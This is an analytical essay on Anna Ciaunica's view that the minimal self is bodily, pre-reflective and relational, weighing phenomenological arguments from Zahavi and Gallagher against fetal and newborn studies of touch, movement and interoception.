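# Anna Ciaunica on the minimal bodily self and pre-reflective self-awareness

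## What the minimal self is, and how philosophers disagree about its origin

Anna Ciaunica is a philosopher and cognitive scientist in Lisbon who studies how selves begin. With various co-authors, Ciaunica argues that people feel the most basic self through the body before they can think about it or put it into words, and that this self starts in the womb, through touch, movement and the sensing of the body's internal state. The womb matters to the account because it means the self begins inside another person's body, which *Back to square one*, a paper on the bodily roots of consciousness, describes as the earliest environment of an experiencing subject.

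Philosophers call this most basic self the minimal self, meaning the form of selfhood present in experience before memory, language or self-description. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychiatrists also use the idea to explain what the schizophrenia spectrum disorders have in common. Some philosophers reject the idea altogether. Ciaunica takes it from Dan Zahavi and Shaun Gallagher in particular, who both work in phenomenology, the tradition founded by Edmund Husserl that studies the structure of experience from the first-person point of view.

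### A pain felt and a pain thought about

Suppose someone walks home with a sore right foot. The foot hurts all the way, but the walker's attention is mostly on the traffic, and they never have to work out whose pain it is. When a friend asks what the pain is like, the walker focuses on it, compares it with yesterday's, and decides that it throbs more than it stabs.

On the way home, the walker had pre-reflective self-awareness, which is an implicit awareness of oneself in having an experience, without attending to oneself. Answering the friend takes reflective self-awareness, in which a person thinks about or attends to themselves or their experience. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, Gallagher and Zahavi use a painful foot to illustrate the same contrast. They also distinguish pre-reflective self-awareness from recognising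 oneself in a mirror, saying "I" and telling the story of one's life.

Implicit self-awareness is still conscious. Jean-Paul Sartre gave the example of a man counting the cigarettes in a case. He is thinking about the cigarettes, not himself, yet if somebody asks what he is doing, he can say at once that he is counting, without looking for evidence. This kind of awareness requires so little that Gallagher and Zahavi attribute it to every creature that feels anything, including many animals.

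### Why Zahavi thinks this is already a self

Zahavi (2015), in *Self and other*, speaks of a self here, though many philosophers would accept all of the above without doing so. He starts from the familiar idea that there is something it is like to have an experience, and adds that it is always like that *for* someone. He calls this for-me-ness, meaning that each experience is given to its subject in a way it is given to no one else. I can see that you are sad, but I do not experience your sadness as you do.

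Zahavi (2018), in *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, illustrates the point with someone who sees an orange, then sees an apple, then remembers the apple. The first and last experiences differ in both their object and the kind of mental act, yet they belong together in a way that experiences in two different people do not. Zahavi's explanation is that both have the same for-me-ness. For him, the minimal self is this for-me-ness, not an owner standing behind the stream of experience. For-me-ness is not an extra sensation alongside the taste of chocolate or the smell of mint. Nor is it the thought "this experience is mine", since a person running for a bus is thinking about the bus.

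The best reason to believe in the minimal self comes from considering an infant in pain, who has no language and few if any concepts. Zahavi points out that anyone who thinks for-me-ness arrives only with concepts must say either that the infant feels nothing, or that the pain is there for the infant as the cot is, as one more public object. Both options are hard to believe, so this seems a strong argument that subjectivity comes before language.

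One can accept that experience is subjective without calling that subjectivity a "self". Zahavi concedes that much of the dispute with people who reserve the word for something richer is about terminology.

Describing experience cannot settle whether for-me-ness is there before we reflect on it. The philosophers Howell and Thompson compare the phenomenologist to someone who believes the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door. Reflection may create the self-awareness we seem to find through it. Zahavi therefore bases his case for pre-reflective self-awareness on an argument about what makes reflection possible. He only outlines the argument, but a fuller version goes roughly like this.

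In reflection, a person examines an experience as an object. For this to be *self*-awareness, they must take the experience as their own. If they do so by spotting a mark that identifies it, they must already know that the mark is a mark of their own experiences. If they learned that through an earlier act of reflection, the same problem arises for that act, and so on without end. If they learn it through the present act, the explanation is circular. So reflection must draw on a pre-reflective self-awareness that does not come from taking oneself as an object.

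Critics make a related regress argument against higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious because a further state represents it. If the further state must also be conscious, it needs a third, and so on. Defenders such as David Rosenthal reply that the further state can be unconscious. This stops the regress, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the rejoinder that it is then unclear why adding one unconscious state to another should make either conscious. Higher-order theorists can probably accept leaving that unexplained.

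The argument about identifying one's own experiences is harder to dismiss, but it is narrower than it may seem. It shows only that people who can reflect must have had something to reflect on. Extending that conclusion to infants requires the separate argument about the infant in pain. Neither argument indicates when in life pre-reflective self-awareness begins or what a body has to do to produce it.

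### Gallagher's minimal self has a body

The term "minimal self" probably goes back to Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, who used it for what remains when everything inessential is removed: consciousness of oneself as the immediate subject of experience, with no extension in time. Gallagher contrasted it with the narrative self, which has a past and a future and which people build from the stories they and others tell about them. A narrative self needs memory of events and a grasp of time. Gallagher cites a boy with damage to the right hemisphere and frontal cortex from birth, who could not remember episodes of his life or gauge how much time had passed, and so could not put a story in order or give it a beginning or an end. A person without these abilities might still have a minimal self, for example as the subject of a toothache.

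Within the minimal self, Gallagher distinguishes the sense of ownership, the feeling that this body is mine, from the sense of agency, the feeling that I am causing this movement. When I reach for a cup, I cannot tell the two apart. When a doctor lifts my arm, I still feel that the arm is mine and that it is moving, but not that I am moving it.

To explain how the senses of agency and ownership can separate, Gallagher borrows a model of motor control from the neuropsychologist Chris Frith. When the brain sends a command to move, it also makes a copy of the command. One process compares this copy with the intended movement before any sensory feedback arrives from the limb, and a match produces the sense of agency. Once the feedback arrives, a second comparison follows, and a match there produces the sense of ownership. If the copy is missing or faulty, the feedback still arrives, so the person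 feels the arm move and feels it as their own, but doesn't feel that they moved it.

Frith extended the model to thinking, to explain why some patients with schizophrenia say that someone else has put thoughts into their minds. Gallagher is cautious about this because thoughts that pop into one's head also come without a sense of agency, yet people do not usually attribute them to someone else. A missing sense of agency therefore cannot fully explain what these patients report.

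José Luis Bermúdez holds that we have bodily sensations and judge that our bodies are our own, but have no additional feeling of ownership. Gallagher (2017), in *Self-defense*, agrees that there is no additional feeling, but holds that ownership is built into proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they move, because to feel a limb in this way is already to feel it as one's own. This reply works, but it makes ownership difficult to test for separately, since ownership never occurs apart from ordinary bodily sensation.

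Gallagher also distinguishes body image from body schema. According to Metapsychology's review of his 2005 book *How the Body Shapes the Mind*, body image concerns how the body appears in perception, while body schema concerns how the body shapes perception. Someone who frowns at a new haircut in the mirror is dealing with their body image, while someone who picks up a hammer without having to look for their own hand first is relying on their body schema. Researchers commonly define the schema as the representation of the body for action, although de Vignemont, Pitron and Alsmith (2021), in *What is the body schema?*, question how much that definition specifies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that image and schema can be impaired separately in neurological patients. Gallagher takes the schema to be innate and says newborns already have a "proprioceptive self".

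Zahavi defines for-me-ness without reference to a body, modelling it on Husserl's "pure ego", which is deliberately poor in content. Gallagher (2023), in *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument*, includes bodily self-awareness in the definition of the minimal self. Zahavi does not think of selves as disembodied, however, and the encyclopedia entry he and Gallagher wrote together gives the lived body a large place in pre-reflective self-awareness.

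The flying man of that title comes from Avicenna, the eleventh-century physician and philosopher. Avicenna imagined a man created fully grown, floating in a void, unable to see, with his limbs spread so that they do not touch. He thought this man would still affirm that he existed. Gallagher uses the example to show how much one has to take away to reach a self without a body. Proprioception fades fairly easily. If you keep an arm still and out of sight for long enough, you lose the feeling of where it is. Interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, is much harder to remove, and people in sensory deprivation experiments become more aware of their heartbeat and breathing. Gallagher raises the possibility, without claiming to have proved it, that these inner sensations help to cause the basic sense that experiences are mine, and even that they are what I ordinarily experience as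 myself. This goes beyond what Zahavi's definition requires and moves towards Ciaunica's view.

### Selfhood as something people acquire

On the opposing view, a being can be conscious without being a self. A newborn feels hunger but is not yet a self. People become selves by dealing with others, who treat them as someone, hold them to standards and teach them to give an account of themselves. The view is attractive because it makes sense of the ordinary idea that a person can fail to be who they want to be. For-me-ness cannot explain this, because it is not something a person can fail at. The view also fits the slow pace of development, since children do not recognise themselves in mirrors until their second year.

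Ciaunica and Fotopoulou (2017), in *The touched self*, name Peter Fonagy and colleagues, Wolfgang Prinz and Hans Bernhard Schmid as holding that people acquire selfhood through social exchange. Fonagy, a psychoanalyst, is best known for work on how infants learn what they feel from caregivers who mirror their feelings back to them. Prinz, a psychologist, goes furthest, holding, as Zahavi reports, that people build not just their self-image but subjectivity itself out of the ways their culture talks about subjects. Prinz defines the self as "me-ness", which is very close to for-me-ness, so the disagreement here is about more than words. He accepts that human beings whom nobody ever treated as selves, as in the story of Kaspar Hauser, the German youth said to have grown up in isolation, would be "unconscious zombies".

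Zahavi calls this absurd, and it is hard to believe of a neglected child, but one can hold that selfhood is acquired without going so far. *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* (2024) defends a version of the view that grants young infants both subjectivity and agency. On this account, they lack a unified representation of the body as their own, and they build one later with a caregiver's help. Zahavi's argument about the infant in pain doesn't refute this account, which doesn't deny that the infant feels pain. Langfur challenges Zahavi more directly in *Cogitor ergo sum*. He argues that the unreflective self-awareness Zahavi takes to be built in arises from exchanges between infant and caregiver.

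Zahavi accepts that society makes much of the self. On his view, people are "both made and found", and in *The Interpersonal Self* he describes a layer between the minimal and the narrative self that develops as children come to feel how others see them, such as in shyness or embarrassment. He also accepts that infants live among other people from the start. But he denies that for-me-ness depends on them constitutively, which would make the relation to others part of what for-me-ness is. This is a much stronger claim than causal dependence, where others are needed to bring something about but form no part of it.

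Ciaunica and Fotopoulou reject the choice between a built-in self and a socially acquired one. They argue that both views rely on a "detached" picture, drawn from vision, in which two subjects face each other at a distance and the only question is whether the first was a self before it met the second. They begin instead with bodies in contact, as when a caregiver holds an infant skin to skin, and conclude that other bodies co-constitute the minimal self "by necessity". In their *Introduction* to the volume containing Ciaunica and Fotopoulou's chapter, Tewes, Durt and Fuchs set it beside a reply by Zahavi, who maintains that a thinner definition of the minimal self can leave other people out. If Ciaunica and Fotopoulou are right, social contact comes far earlier than Prinz's discussion of culture suggests. But early contact alone would not show that other bodies co-constitute the self "by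 necessity", because an infant's dependence on another body could be only causal even if it was there from the very beginning.

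## Ciaunica's argument that the self begins in touch and bodily regulation

No single paper contains Ciaunica's whole argument, but its steps appear in work from 2017 to 2021. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. Perception serves survival, and what people perceive now depends on priors, the expectations their brains already have. Ciaunica, Roepstorff and colleagues (2021), in *Whatever Next and Close to My Self*, take this from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and correcting the errors. It is a theoretical assumption.
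2. The first priors form in the womb. Ciaunica, Constant, Preissl and Fotopoulou argue for this in *The First Prior* (2021). The claim is empirical.
3. Touch and the other proximal senses, meaning those that work at or within the body, develop before sight. Ciaunica and Crucianelli give these senses priority in *Minimal Self-Awareness* (2019). This claim is also empirical.
4. Touch tells people about themselves and the world at once. Ciaunica and colleagues take this from the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty. It is a philosophical claim about what touch is like.
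5. A fetus or newborn stays alive only through another person's body. *The First Prior* covers the fetus, and Fotopoulou and Tsakiris (2017), in *Mentalizing homeostasis*, cover the newborn. This is empirical.
6. So the minimal self is bodily, pre-reflective and relational. Ciaunica and Fotopoulou drew this conclusion in *The touched self*, and it is philosophical.

The empirical steps describe how a developing body picks up information and stays alive, but not whether the fetus experiences any of this. A conclusion about the minimal self also requires the premise that the earliest way of sensing a body is already a way of being aware of oneself. Ciaunica acknowledges this gap. She and her colleagues leave open how their account fits the traditional picture of pre-reflective self-awareness, and Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica (2024) write in *Sensorimotor foundations of self-consciousness in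 utero* that researchers have yet to establish the link between early perception and subjective experience.

Ciaunica also uses the word "minimal" differently from Zahavi. For Zahavi, the minimal self is whatever every experience must have. In the MIND Foundation's *Understanding the bodily roots of conscious experience*, Ciaunica compares it to a seed, which contains the information for the tree to come. What comes first in development may not be part of every later experience, so Ciaunica needs some reason to think that it continues to underlie experience. Touch is the best candidate because it starts early and never stops.

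### Touching and being touched

Ciaunica objects to starting from vision partly because what matters most for survival is close to the body. For example, a person admiring the clouds while drinking coffee forgets the clouds when they notice a spider next to their hand.

Touch also differs from sight because I can see you without your seeing me, but I cannot touch you without your touching me. Merleau-Ponty called this duality *touchant/touché* (touching/touched). In Ciaunica's example, when I hold my partner's hand, I feel both that his skin is warm and that mine is cold.

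The argument depends on the claim that a person cannot feel an object without also feeling their own body. Mutual contact alone is not enough, since two bricks in a wall also touch each other. The claim seems right for adults. If you press a fingertip against the edge of a table, you can attend to either the edge or the dent in your finger. Ciaunica and colleagues conclude that the skin connects the self to the world as well as separating the two.

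Feeling one's skin is not obviously the same as feeling it as one's own. Gallagher would say it is, but anyone who sides with Bermúdez can accept everything Merleau-Ponty says about touch and still deny that touch includes a feeling of ownership.

### Why a caress counts as interoception

Affective touch is slow and gentle, like a caress. Nerve fibres called C-tactile afferents carry part of the signal, along with the fibres that serve ordinary touch. Ciaunica and Fotopoulou put affective touch in the same category as hunger, although textbooks traditionally class touch among the senses directed at the outside world.

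They rely on a newer definition of interoception, which Fotopoulou and Tsakiris take from the neuroscientist Bud Craig and others. The older definition is perception of the body from within, while the newer one is perception of the body's physiological condition, wherever the cause is. Thirst is interoceptive because it is a perception that the body is short of water, whereas seeing a river ahead is not. Pain from an insect sting is also interoceptive, although the insect is outside the body. So is a caress, because it seems mainly to signal how the touch affects the body, and much less what is touching it. An anatomical argument for the newer definition is that interoceptive signals seem to travel by specialised pathways in the spinal cord and brain.

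If a caress is interoceptive, another person can act directly on interoception, which many neuroscientists treat as the most private part of the self. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris therefore use affective touch as their model case of *shared* interoception.

The classification alone is weak support, however, because someone who prefers the older definition can describe a caress as an outward-facing sensation with good effects on the body. The argument depends on whether those effects help to build an infant's sense of its body, which is still uncertain. *Development of interoception*, a 2026 review, describes a mother's affective touch only as a "potential mechanism". There is less evidence from before birth. Ciaunica and colleagues cite a suggestion, from an article in the journal *Medical Hypotheses*, that amniotic fluid moving over the fine hair on a fetus might stimulate C-tactile fibres.

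### A cold newborn on a caregiver's chest

Homeostasis is the process of keeping bodily conditions within the limits needed for survival, and temperature regulation is the textbook case. Suppose a midwife has just weighed a newborn, and the baby is getting cold. Nerve endings in the baby's skin respond to the cold. The baby's brain has a prior, presumably inherited, that the body will stay near 37 °C, so the incoming signals produce a prediction error.

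A brain can reduce a prediction error in two ways. It can change the prediction, or it can act so that the input changes. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference treats both as ways of lowering a single quantity, the free energy *F*, which is never smaller than the surprise of the sensory data:

F ≥ −ln p(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of the observations *o* under the organism's own model, so improbable observations mean high surprise. Either route works for most errors. If it is colder outside than I thought, I can change my mind about the weather. But a baby whose brain came to expect a body temperature of 30 °C would soon die, so its temperature has to be corrected through action.

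Fotopoulou and Tsakiris describe an adult who gets cold and walks until warm. A newborn cannot walk or fetch a blanket. Ciaunica and colleagues go a little too far in saying that babies cannot regulate themselves, because newborns make some heat by burning brown fat. But newborns lose heat quickly and can do little else about the cold except cry.

The caregiver hears the baby crying, feels its cold skin, and lays it on their bare chest, expecting this to warm it. Heat passes from the caregiver's skin to the baby's and the prediction error shrinks, so the caregiver's body has solved a problem that the baby's body detected. Ciaunica calls it co-homeostasis when two bodies regulate their states together, although here the dependence is lopsided, since the caregiver would be fine without the baby.

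The warmth comes with pressure, a particular smell and the rise and fall of a chest. After enough repetitions, the baby's brain can predict warmth from contact, so its model of the baby's temperature now includes someone else's body among the causes. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris call building such models "embodied mentalization". They think babies learn where their own bodies end by the same process. A parent who tickles a baby usually giggles at the same time, so the baby may at first experience the sound and the tickle as a single bodily event. When the two no longer coincide, the baby has a reason to separate them.

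Fonagy stresses the caregiver's understanding, but Fotopoulou and Tsakiris think the caregiver's body contributes a great deal before the caregiver's mind plays a part. They cite a finding that babies under six months stop crying and their hearts slow when their mothers carry them around, compared with when their mothers sit and hold them. A mother presumably understands her baby equally well whether she is walking or sitting, so this is a good point against Fonagy. But if motion is what calms the baby, a mechanical cradle might do as well, and then the finding would not show that the baby needs another person's body.

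Fotopoulou and Tsakiris also concede that a baby without caregivers would still be conscious. In their view, evolution supplies the capacity for a minimal self, and caregivers shape the particular quality of the baby's experiences. This is weaker than the claim of necessity in *The touched self*, which Fotopoulou co-wrote the same year. The example of the cold newborn fits the weaker claim better, because the caregiver changes what the baby feels and comes to expect, but the baby could feel the cold before anybody picked it up.

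### From skin contact to pregnancy

One way to resist this conclusion is to start earlier in development, as Ciaunica has done over the years. *The touched self* is mostly about early infancy, when babies cannot yet move well enough to explore for themselves and depend on other people's touch to organise their sensations. *Minimal Self-Awareness* takes a developmental view of the same question. *The body comes first*, a paper on mothers and infants, cites it for the hypothesis that mutual regulation might support an infant's perception of its bodily self. Ciaunica and colleagues also cite it for the idea that the most basic models of perception and action emerge in the womb.

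*The First Prior* makes pregnancy the central case and introduces the term co-embodiment for one body developing within another. The fetus is in contact with the other body from the start. For about nine months the two organisms share resources and, in Ciaunica's description, negotiate the regulation of their states. Ciaunica stresses that this applies to everyone, because even people who will never be pregnant grew inside another person.

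*Nested selves* (2024), by Ciaunica, Levin, Fernando Rosas, Friston and others, extends the account from the nervous system to the immune system. During pregnancy, two immune systems have to manage an exchange of resources and information while each keeps its own organism viable. The paper also describes an earlier stage, when interactions between cells determine how many individuals a single sheet of embryonic cells will become, so biological individuality is established during the embryo's development.

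The word "self" has changed meaning here. In immunology it refers to the body's own tissue, as opposed to foreign material. An organism can have a self in that sense without having any conscious experience.

### Markov blankets

*Nested selves* describes the relation between the two organisms with a concept from statistics, the Markov blanket. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) gives the standard definition. Divide everything into internal states μ, external states η and blanket states *b*. The blanket states form a Markov blanket if

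p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

The inside and the outside are independent once the state of the Markov blanket is known. In Ciaunica's example of a cell membrane, if you knew everything about the membrane at a given moment, you would learn nothing more about the cell's interior by studying the fluid around it. Friston's version divides the blanket into sensory states, which internal states do not influence, and active states, which external states do not influence.

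Markov blankets appeal to Ciaunica because they connect two systems as well as separating them, much as the skin does. In pregnancy, the mother and fetus would share one. The placenta is the obvious candidate, since oxygen and nutrients reach the fetus through it.

However, a statistical boundary need not be the boundary of a self. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for identifying which variables in a model can be ignored. Bruineberg, Dolega, Dewhurst and Baltieri distinguish these "Pearl blankets", which belong to the model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. Finding a Pearl blanket does not establish that there is a Friston blanket, because a scientist who chose different variables would draw a different boundary.

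Even if the boundaries are real, there are too many of them. A liver cell has one, and so perhaps do the liver, the fetus, and the fetus and pregnant person together. The formula doesn't determine which of these is a self, so some further criterion is needed. The mathematics also doesn't support a shared self over two separate ones. *The fetus/infant*, a 2026 paper on attachment, uses active inference to model mother and fetus as two agents that influence each other, each with its own model. I think the Markov blanket is useful mainly for stating Ciaunica's view precisely and adds little evidence for it.

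### How much body the theory needs

*Body as first teacher* (2025) concludes that most active-inference accounts use a weak and possibly trivial notion of embodiment, and that those with a stronger notion get it from somewhere other than active inference. The example of the cold newborn shows why. The theory requires a source of signals, a model that predicts them and some way of acting on them, and a greenhouse thermostat could meet the same description. The equations don't require the source to be a living body, or the body to do anything more than supply data to a brain.

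This is awkward for Ciaunica, who gives the body a much larger role. *The forgotten body*, a 2024 letter in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, objects to the assumption that activity in the cortex is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. An account in which the body only supplies data to the brain is quite close to that assumption. Ciaunica's strong claims about the body come from phenomenology and facts about development, so they could be true even if active inference is wrong, but she also can't use active inference to support them.

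*Body as first teacher* proposes a remedy that also starts in the womb. It hypothesizes that rhythmic activity such as the fetal heartbeat trains the developing brain. The heartbeat could drive the growth of neurons, give the brain a regular signal to learn to model, and help coordinate oscillations across its networks. The body would then help form the mind. Because the heartbeat is the fetus's own, the hypothesis supports the claim that the self is bodily but not the claim that it is relational.

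Ciaunica's own recent work has moved in a similar direction. Alekseeva and Ciaunica (2025), in *It Is Movement All the Way Down*, distinguish bodily movements, such as heartbeats and breathing, from bodily actions, such as reaching for a glass or walking to the shop. They propose that a coherent sense of self depends on coupling the two, and that combining signals from different senses is not enough. As evidence, they cite studies in which runners' heartbeats synchronized with their strides. They acknowledge that such coupling may simply make running more efficient, and the studies fall far short of showing that a sense of self depends on it. The paper still mentions the womb, but rhythm now has the central place that another person's touch had in 2017.

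### Why the bodily self goes unnoticed

Ciaunica argues that people feel a bodily self all the time but rarely notice it because the experience is transparent. An experience is transparent when we perceive through it without noticing it, as with a clean window, but could attend to it if we tried. Ciaunica and colleagues imagine someone who hesitates in the street, turns left, and then realises that they had glimpsed the sign of a French bistro and were hungry. The sign and the hunger were transparent until that moment. The firing of the person's neurons doesn't count as transparent, because nobody can attend to it.

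In the same way, people forget the shirt they are wearing until it itches and becomes "opaque". A blind person's cane is a weaker comparison because its user has to attend to what the tip is touching.

On a predictive processing account, the bodily self fades into the background because it is always there. The brain turns down signals it can predict, which frees it to deal with unexpected ones. Someone picking a cherry, for example, feels the cherry distinctly but hardly feels their arm moving towards it. Signals from one's own body are the most predictable of all, and Alekseeva and Ciaunica argue that the steady rhythms of heart, breath and walking are especially easy to turn down.

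The explanation is plausible, but Ciaunica and colleagues describe transparent information as "non-conscious" until a person attends to it, whereas pre-reflective self-awareness, as Zahavi and Gallagher define it, is conscious all along. If my heartbeat and the pressure of my shirt are non-conscious until I think of them, they cannot make up my pre-reflective self-awareness the rest of the time.

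Ciaunica could reply that these sensations are conscious but faint. This would fit a passage that Ciaunica and colleagues quote from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio about a background feeling of "life itself". But it would also bring back the problem of the refrigerator light, because people can report a background feeling only by attending to it. Ciaunica therefore looks for evidence in cases where the background feeling seems to fail, especially depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from their self, their body or the world.

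## What studies of fetuses and newborns show

Ciaunica bases her claim that the self begins in the womb on studies of how fetuses and newborns move and respond to touch, since cases of depersonalisation concern people who already have a self. These studies measure bodily control, so how well they support her claim depends largely on whether bodily control that early is evidence of self-awareness.

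According to Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica, ultrasound shows embryos bending their heads or rumps sideways at 7 weeks and 2 days of gestation, counted from the mother's last period. Reflexes appear at about the same time. At 7 or 8 weeks, stroking the skin near the mouth makes the neck muscles on the other side contract and pull the face away. *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior* describes this reflex and adds that it is hard to tell whether an early movement is spontaneous or a response to something, such as the mother moving. Researchers who want evidence of more than reflexes therefore look for planning, meaning movements whose course depends on where they will end.

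### A hand on its way to the eye

Adults move a hand more carefully towards their eye than towards their mouth. In *The Development of Upper Limb Movements* (2013), Zoia, Blason and colleagues describe their 2007 study, in which they found that fetuses do the same. They filmed eight fetuses for 20 minutes at a time at 14, 18 and 22 weeks, using ultrasound that gives moving three-dimensional images, and tracked the hand movements. At 22 weeks, hands moving towards the eye had a lower top speed, reached that speed sooner and spent longer slowing down than hands moving towards the mouth. They concluded that the fetus anticipates what the touch will feel like and adjusts the movement accordingly.

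For the 2013 paper, Zoia and colleagues followed eight babies from 14 weeks of gestation to their first birthday. The pattern was present at 22 weeks of gestation and again a month after birth. By two months it had gone, and if anything the babies spent longer slowing down on the way to their mouths. Zoia and colleagues suggest that babies have to learn to reach again once they can see and no longer have fluid around them.

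That may be right, but the numbers are very small. At 22 weeks they analysed eleven movements to the eye and twelve to the mouth across all eight fetuses, and the results for three months include only three movements to the eye. The ultrasound also took only four images a second. Averaged over all the ages, movements to the eye lasted about a quarter of a second, or one ultrasound frame, longer than movements to the mouth.

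Twin fetuses can reach for each other as well as themselves, so researchers can compare the two kinds of movement. Castiello, Becchio and colleagues (2010) filmed five pairs at 14 and 18 weeks for *Wired to Be Social*. At both ages, movements towards the other twin took the longest and had the longest slowing-down phase, followed by movements to the eye and then to the mouth. The share of movements that ended on the other twin rose to 29% by 18 weeks. Castiello and colleagues conclude that twins plan movements aimed at each other from the 14th week.

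The differences in timing were consistent across the ten fetuses, but they do not show that a fetus was aiming at its twin. The researchers sorted the movements by where the hand stopped, and a hand may slow down differently when it meets a soft, moving body than when it meets the wall of the womb. Growth could also explain the rise in contact, since twins have less room at 18 weeks than at 14. The researchers call movements towards the twin "predominant over self-directed actions", but their data do not support this. At 18 weeks, they counted 96 movements towards the twin and 148 towards the fetus's own face.

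Ciaunica's papers give different dates for when fetuses start planning their movements. In 2021, Ciaunica and colleagues put it at 22 weeks for single fetuses, but Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica write that by 18 weeks a fetus moves its hands with "prospective awareness" of what it will feel. For single fetuses, 22 weeks is the better date, because Zoia's group looked for a difference between hand movements toward the eye and toward the mouth at 18 weeks and did not find one. Twins showed this difference at 14 weeks, perhaps because they mature faster, as Castiello and colleagues suggest. The 18-week figure may come from conflating the two studies.

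A later study by some of the same researchers, including Zoia and Castiello, gives a little support for anticipation at 18 weeks. In *The origin of human handedness and its role in pre-birth motor control*, Parma, Brasselet and colleagues (2017) found that from 18 weeks, fetuses reached faster for the eye and mouth with the hand that was dominant when they were nine. But one hand could be better coordinated than the other without the fetus anticipating anything.

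### Opening the mouth before the hand arrives

A fetus that opens its mouth before its hand gets there seems to expect the hand. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica date this to 19 weeks, as do Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner (2019) in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures*. The date comes from a 2006 study by Myowa-Yamakoshi and Takeshita, which doesn't really support it. According to *The development of anticipation in the fetus*, by Reissland, Francis and colleagues, that study compared 27 fetuses in two groups. The younger group ranged from 19 to 27 weeks and averaged 24.6, so 19 weeks is only the bottom of the range. In both groups, about half of the arm movements ended at the mouth, which was most often closed at first and then open. The study didn't analyze the sequence closely enough to show whether the mouth opened in expectation of the hand or because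 the hand had touched it.

Reissland and colleagues recorded whether fetuses moved their mouths before or after touching their faces. They scanned 15 fetuses at about 24, 28, 32 and 36 weeks and saw 604 face touches. They counted a mouth movement as anticipation if it came up to five seconds before the touch, and as a reaction if it started within five seconds after the touch ended. With each week of age, the proportion of anticipatory movements rose by around 8% and the proportion of reactive movements fell by around 3%.

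This is better evidence than the hand speeds of Zoia's single fetuses, because it comes from far more movements. But five seconds is a long time, and the researchers pooled eleven kinds of mouth movement, including pressing the lips together, so an "anticipatory" movement need not have been an opening. Some of these movements must have come before a touch by chance, though chance would not explain the rise with age unless older fetuses also move their mouths more in general. So the change is probably real, but it happens gradually over the last months of pregnancy, with no definite starting date.

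The evidence on touch from outside the womb is more mixed. Ciaunica and colleagues report a study by Marx and Nagy in which fetuses moved their arms, heads and mouths more when their mothers touched their own abdomens. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica report that fetuses moved less when their mothers did this, and did not respond the same way to another adult's touch. The two results may come from different experiments, but they leave it unclear how a fetus normally responds to its mother's touch. Even if fetuses reliably respond differently to their mother and another adult, they may be responding to the mother's arm movements and tensing muscles as she strokes her abdomen.

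### A newborn's own hand and someone else's

When something brushes a newborn's cheek, the baby turns its mouth towards the touch, a reflex known as rooting. Rochat and Hespos (1997) tested babies within a day of birth and at four weeks, comparing their responses when an experimenter's finger touched the cheek and when their own hand did. According to Georgie and colleagues, the babies rooted almost three times as often towards the finger as towards their own hand.

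A baby who touches its own cheek feels the contact in both the hand and the cheek, while someone else's finger is felt only in the cheek. Babies therefore seem to respond from birth to this double touch, an idea Ciaunica takes from Merleau-Ponty. However, they may do so without feeling that the hand is theirs. It is hard to tickle yourself because the brain turns down signals it can predict. In an experiment by Blakemore and colleagues, people used one hand to move a robot arm, and a second robot then stroked their other hand. The longer the delay between the movement and the stroke, the more it tickled. If a newborn's brain turns down the touch of its own hand in the same way, this would weaken the rooting reflex whether or not the baby had any sense of itself.

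Rochat (2019), in *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development*, uses the rooting result to help argue that babies are born with "self-unity", a sense of themselves as organised wholes, distinct from other things. Newborns bring a hand to their mouth when they taste sugar solution. They prefer to look at another baby's face when it is stroked in time with their own cheek, but not if the face is upside down. At a few weeks old, they pull their heads back from a growing shadow that seems about to hit them, but not from one that seems about to miss.

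There is good evidence that young babies respond to their bodies as wholes, but much less evidence of interoception. Rochat writes that newborns are sensitive to their own heartbeat, but cites a study of five-month-olds, who looked longer at a figure moving out of time with their heart than at one moving in time with it. Musculus, Tünte and colleagues (2021), in *An Embodied Cognition Perspective on the Role of Interoception*, called this the only published study of heartbeat perception in infants. This gap is serious because Ciaunica includes interoception among the senses in which the self begins.

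Rochat also argues that self-unity must come before learning, because babies could not develop as they do without it. But Woźniak (2024), in *How to grow a self*, shows how a fetus might get something similar by learning. Suppose its brain starts with no model of what causes its sensations, so that all of them are noise. The fetus moves at random, and whenever it moves an arm, much the same pattern of touch and muscle sensation follows. It also feels its mother's movements, but these have no regular connection with its motor commands. If its brain can detect statistical patterns, it could therefore sort sensations into those it can predict from its commands and those it cannot. These two categories would be its first models of itself and of everything else.

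Woźniak does not claim that the fetus is conscious of any of this. Woźniak thinks interoception is a poor place to start, because signals from inside the body change more slowly than movements and are less useful for distinguishing what the fetus causes from what it doesn't. This view fits Ciaunica's recent work on movement better than it fits the earlier emphasis on warmth and caresses.

### What happened to newborn imitation

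Gallagher and the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff based their case for an early self on imitation. Meltzoff had reported that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues or open their mouths. A newborn can see the adult's tongue but has never seen its own, so to copy the gesture it would have to match what it sees with a part of its body that it only feels. Gallagher and Meltzoff concluded that babies are born with a body schema and some sense of the difference between themselves and others.

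Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) then tested 106 infants at four ages between one and nine weeks, with eleven models to copy. The infants were as likely to make a gesture after seeing something else as after seeing the gesture itself. If babies stick out their tongues whenever they are interested, researchers who compare only a few gestures can easily mistake this for copying. Meltzoff and others dispute the analysis, but Rochat, who would like to use the evidence for newborn imitation, calls it "controversial", and it can no longer support a theory of the self by itself.

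An account based on touch mostly avoids this problem, because a baby can root less towards its own hand than towards someone else's without matching what it sees to what it feels. The stroked-face experiment does depend on such a match, so Ciaunica would do better not to rely on that experiment.

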